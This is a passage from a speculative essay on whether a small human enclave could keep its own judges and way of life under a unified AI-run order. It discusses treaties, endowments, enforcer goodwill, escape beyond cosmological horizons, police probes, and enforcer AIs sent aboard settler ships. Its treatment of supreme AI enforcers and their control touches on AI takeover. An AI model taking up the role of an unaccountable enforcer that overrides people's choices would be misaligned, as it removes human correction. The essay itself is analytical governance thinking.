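This doubt may be overstated, because checking that an AI will keep one short promise could be much easier than instilling all human values in it. A bargain might suit people who had learned only how to check the promise. The survey's other doubt is harder to answer. If one side is vastly more capable, it will make an offer and the other side will take it, with little bargaining.

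### Three kinds of guarantee

An endowment would give the enclave property of its own. The terms matter a great deal here, because a fixed amount of property leaves its owners exposed to being outgrown and a share of the whole economy does not. Suppose that at the founding Aldermoor receives a fund worth only a tenth of its yearly income, invested in the outside economy at 30%. If the valley leaves the fund alone for twenty years, it will be worth

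0.1 × 190 = 19

years of the valley's original income, or almost thirteen years of what it earns by then. The valley could pay its land tax, buy medicine and give leavers a decent start.

However, an enclave's fund also depends on whoever keeps its accounts. In 1887 the United States began to divide tribal lands among individual Native Americans. It held much of the land in trust and collected rent for grazing, timber and oil on the owners' behalf. It kept such poor records that a century later it could not work out what it owed them. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet tribe, sued in 1996, and the government settled for $3.4 billion in 2009. Cobell could take her case to independent courts. If a unified order kept the accounts and also ran the courts, it could lose a fund as small as Aldermoor's without noticing, and Aldermoor would have no independent court in which to sue.

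Physical assets inside the valley, such as the dam and a small drug factory, are harder to take away remotely. But they don't grow, so Aldermoor would also want assets that do.

A treaty can cover things that money can't buy, such as the right to have human judges, but the injured side may be unable to recover them after a breach. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the hills. Hong Kong had no tribunal to rule on breaches, and Próspera's can probably award only damages. Treaties work best while both sides still need something from each other, and with a growth gap of 128 to 1, the order needs very little from the enclave.

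The third possibility is that the enforcer wants the enclave to continue. This is the only guarantee that doesn't weaken as the enclave falls behind, and it may get stronger, since sparing the valley requires less sacrifice every year. The Amish exemption rests on something like this, a mild goodwill among people who could repeal the law but don't think it worth the effort. This guarantee is also the hardest to check beforehand, for the same reasons that any promise by a supreme agency is hard to trust.

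A treaty, an endowment and a well-meaning enforcer can support one another to some extent. The endowment gives Aldermoor the means to monitor the treaty, and the enforcer can learn from the treaty what the valley agreed to. But if the enforcer's goals are bad, it can ignore the treaty and take the valley's dam.

Even if an enforcer has good goals, it matters whether it wants the people of Aldermoor to live well or to live as they choose. The valley's human judges will sometimes convict an innocent person whom an AI judge would have acquitted. An enforcer that wants residents to live well would have a reason to step in each time.

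## Could distance in space make leaving irreversible?

An enforcer can overrule Aldermoor's judges only if it can reach Aldermoor, so some of the valley's people might try to move out of its reach. Under a unified order, nowhere on Earth is out of reach, but somewhere far enough away in space might be, because no ship or signal can travel faster than light.

### How far is far enough?

Suppose a group from the valley settles a planet 1,000 light-years away and builds something that the common rules forbid. Light takes 1,000 years to bring the news to Earth, and any ship or weapon that the order sends in response takes at least another 1,000 years to arrive. The settlers can therefore do as they like for at least 2,000 years, or 3,000 if the order's ships travel at half the speed of light.

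They get this long only if the order waits for them to break a rule. It could send a police ship after them straight away. If the settlers travel at 90% of the speed of light and the police ship leaves a year later at 99%, it starts 0.9 light-years behind and catches them after

0.9 ÷ (0.99 − 0.90) = 10 years.

Within our galaxy, settlers who leave openly need ships at least as fast as the order's, and an order that controls shipbuilding can keep settlers from getting them.

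Much further away, the expansion of the universe helps the settlers. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limits under the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. Gravity holds together the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and some fifty smaller galaxies), but the space between it and its neighbours is stretching. A signal sent today can therefore never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The limit for a round trip is half that, about 8.2 billion light-years. Settlers who went further could never send word home, and nobody on Earth could respond to anything they did there.

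Each year, the outer limit of what ships can reach moves inwards by about one light-year, and about three galaxies pass beyond it. This can make a head start permanent. If settlers travel at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy 1,000 light-years short of the limit, pursuers with equally fast ships must leave within about 1,000 years or they will never arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, suggest that an oppressed or criminal group might escape like this if its rulers learned too late which way it had gone. They think this is more plausible for a civilisation that already covers several stars.

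| Where the settlers live | Earliest response from Earth to what they do | Does expansion ever cut them off? |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes, by radio | No |
| The nearest star after the Sun | 8.5 years | No |
| A planet 1,000 light-years away | 2,000 years | No |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | No |
| The Virgo cluster of galaxies | 100 million years | Yes, in roughly 100 billion years |
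| A galaxy more than 8.2 billion light-years away | None is possible | Yes, by the time they arrive |

After about 150 billion years, every group of galaxies will be isolated from the others. Ord suggests that each outpost might then have much more freedom to run itself as it chooses, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest.

All these figures depend on current cosmology, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives the same warning about its own timeline of the far future. Galaxy surveys in 2024 and 2025 found hints that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, may be weakening. If it weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, Ord's limits would disappear, and no distance would put settlers permanently out of reach.

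### What the journey takes

Sending a small object to another galaxy takes surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and anything else it carries plans for. With the fusion rocket it needs for braking, it weighs 15 tonnes at launch and leaves at 80% of the speed of light. Launching two of these probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed would take about six hours of the Sun's output, collected with mirrors made from the planet Mercury. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

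An order with those mirrors could launch a single probe without noticing the expense, but Aldermoor could not. Each launch uses about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, half of which the launcher wastes. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figure, and a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so one launch would take

1.8 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹³ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.7

years of the whole world's energy.

The valley's people also couldn't go in person. A 30-gram machine might carry instructions for growing human bodies at the destination, or digital copies of people. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could store the minds of everyone in Britain, so Aldermoor's 50,000 residents would fit into less than a milligram. But the residents themselves would still be in the valley, under the order's rules. A ship for living people would need far more energy, and Ord thinks journeys between galaxies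 would be particularly difficult for them.

### Could the settlers hold a star?

Settlers who have 2,000 years to themselves must still survive whatever arrives afterwards. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks it plausible that star systems will be strongly defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it.

Wiblin's *War in space* explains an argument for this by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. A laser beam from Andromeda would give no warning, but its gunners would see their targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet, whose orbit is predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that kept changing course at random. Missiles near the speed of light can steer as they approach, but the defenders only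 have to nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. An invasion fleet has to brake, and its exhaust would make it visible for thousands of years.

The argument assumes that no unknown physics helps the attackers and that the two sides are equally advanced. It also assumes that the defenders have scattered their people and machines widely and are watching the sky. A young settlement would meet few of these conditions. Wiblin makes the same point about humanity today, which lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

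Defenders also get less warning when an attack comes from nearby or travels faster. Light from a launch 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a missile at 90% of the speed of light takes 1,111, which leaves the defenders 111 years to prepare. At 99% they have ten years, and at 99.9% they have one. The essay *Colder war* disputes the defenders' advantage, arguing that a solar system would not see such attackers until it was too late.

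JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects weapons to defeat every defence eventually. Countries take centuries to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several mistakes in Millidge's reasoning, including an error of ten orders of magnitude, but says the conclusion may still be right.

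Even if Millidge is right that defenders have an advantage, a large enough attacker could overcome it. Suppose that taking a star system requires 1,000 times the resources its owners use to defend it. Settlers with one system would then be safe from a rival with 100 systems, but an order with a million could take theirs if it cared enough.

Messages would reach the settlers more easily than missiles would. *Space settlement and the time of perils* notes that even writers who favour settling space think settlements would remain exposed to dangerous information. An order with very persuasive AI might not need to invade if it could persuade the settlers' grandchildren to rejoin.

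### Who gets the stars?

If star systems are easy to hold, whoever gets them first may keep them indefinitely. MacAskill allows that the owners might later trade some or give them away, but he thinks the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get nearly everything. At an auction, the richest would do best and could lock in their wealth. A principled procedure might be fairer, but the effects of any mistake in its principles would last just as long.

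The choice would matter enormously to Aldermoor. If eight billion people shared the Milky Way's 100 billion or so stars equally, the valley would get

50,000 ÷ 8 billion × 100 billion = 625,000

of them. Suppose that the order held an auction instead, after twenty years in which the outside world had grown 128 times richer relative to the valley. If everyone spent the same share of their wealth, Aldermoor could buy about 5,000 stars. Under "finders keepers" it would get none, because it couldn't afford to launch a probe.

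Defence-dominance therefore helps a community only if it already has a star. It also protects existing owners from anyone who arrives later, and the largest owner would probably be the order. Founders who wanted people to be able to leave for space would have to reserve places for them before settlement began.

### An order that gets there first

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a dominant group could best prevent escape by sending "police probes" to most of the universe before anybody else left. The probes could stay hidden and inactive until someone arrived, so the order wouldn't have to chase anyone. It would have this reason to send them even if it had no other use for other galaxies. The low energy needed for launches, which seems to make escape easy, would also let the order close off nearly every destination using only a few hours of the Sun's energy output.

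A more generous order might let people go anywhere, provided every ship carried an AI to enforce the common rules. Settlers 1,000 light-years away would still live under the order, with an enforcer that could respond within seconds.

Such an AI could preserve some of what distance takes away, for example by guaranteeing passage to another settlement for anyone who wanted it. However, if it had a fault, nobody on Earth could correct it for at least 2,000 years, so its designers would have to be nearly certain that both the rules and the machine were sound. It would also have to stop the settlers from building anything that could overpower it, which would restrict their science for as long as the AI lasted.

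Neyman's night watchman would go further and forbid early claims to space. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asks readers to imagine that in 1700 England gave the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. Neyman thinks we should regard such a treaty as illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for people born later and did not understand how much they were giving away. For the same reasons, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe from today's governments and launched probes to settle it, the night watchman would stop the probes.

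Humanity would lose very little by waiting. Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a 1,000-year ban would put some 3,000 galaxies out of reach, or only 0.00002% of the total. But for people in Aldermoor who want to leave, a 1,000-year ban is as bad as a permanent one.

The ban might also never end. Neyman admits to not having worked out how to open space to claims later. The reader who worried about failed talks saw no obvious fallback for places that nobody owns. If talks on opening space failed, the ban would presumably continue, so any power that preferred the ban could keep it in place by refusing to agree.

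Neyman's reasons count most against large claims. A group that took one star out of 100 billion and never spread would deprive later people of almost nothing. But a probe that can copy itself could turn a small claim into a large one, so the order would need some way to hold the group to its promise, and the likeliest way is to put an AI on the ship. (Present law would not let the group found a state either. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, and it leaves a spacecraft and its crew under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it.)

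### Where somebody controls the air

Settlers who got away from the order could still be oppressed by one another. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who has written about liberty in space since 2008, argues that settlements beyond Earth will be prone to tyranny because people there depend on machines for the air they breathe. A dissident in Aldermoor can walk out of the valley, but on Mars she would need a pressure suit, a vehicle and another place with air, and the people who run the oxygen plant may control all three. They would also have a legitimate reason to watch everybody closely, since one saboteur could kill the whole settlement.

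If there is only vacuum outside, a settler's outside option, o, is worth nothing. The limit u − o + c is then at least u, the full value of her life there to her.

Cockell recommends designing settlements for freedom from the start, for instance with many separate oxygen plants instead of one, so that no single group can cut off the supply. Neighbouring settlements would also help, because they would give residents somewhere to go. But if a group travels 1,000 light-years alone to escape the order, its children will be born under one government with no other within reach. Ten communities that left together and settled around the same star could at least offer one another's members a way out.

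### People and dangers out of reach

The founders choose how far to go, and their descendants have to live with that choice. If a founder turns out to be cruel, a victim 1,000 light-years away can send a plea for help, but rescuers would arrive 2,000 years later at the earliest, after about eighty generations. Mill's rule lets outsiders help victims who ask for it, but their help would come too late for her. If the victims were digital minds running at 100 times human speed, they would experience 200,000 years before rescuers arrived. To protect such people, the order would have to act before the ship left.

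Distant settlements might also endanger everyone else. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), argues against colonising space for now. Technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also be used to aim one at it. Colonies on Mars or the asteroids would probably seek independence, and as their people grew less like those on Earth, both sides might find it harder to avoid war. Deudney fears that whoever controlled the space around Earth could dominate everyone below, so expansion might produce the tyranny that settlers hope to escape. He would use space mainly to protect the Earth and to support arms control.

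*Space settlement and the time of perils* responds to Deudney, and to similar warnings from the philosopher Émile Torres, by pointing out how long journeys between settlements would take. It accepts that many settlements would remain vulnerable but questions whether all of them would. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls Torres's picture of the future "Hobbesian" and says the greater worry is that such warnings will delay human flourishing in space. Long journeys do weaken the case for expecting wars between stars, since conquest would bring so little gain. They are a much weaker answer to Deudney's main concern, the solar system, where an asteroid could arrive within a few years.

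JordanStone argues that one settlement could endanger others even if nobody wants to conquer anything. It could release self-copying weapons that spread from star to star, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. JordanStone guesses there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible at all. But even a tiny yearly risk from each settlement adds up across many settlements, as it would across many communities able to make a pandemic virus. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could put some settlements beyond the reach of any such disaster.

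The same limit would protect Earth from the settlers. If they went so far that nothing they sent could ever reach Earth, the order would have no security reason to object to their leaving. Settlements a few thousand light-years away are harder to accept, because their weapons can still reach Earth and inspectors can't keep up with what happens there.

An order might let people leave for good if they travelled past the point of no return, but it would have to make sure that they didn't stop before reaching it. It could send an AI with them that would switch itself off once the ship had passed that point, though the settlers would have to trust it to do so.
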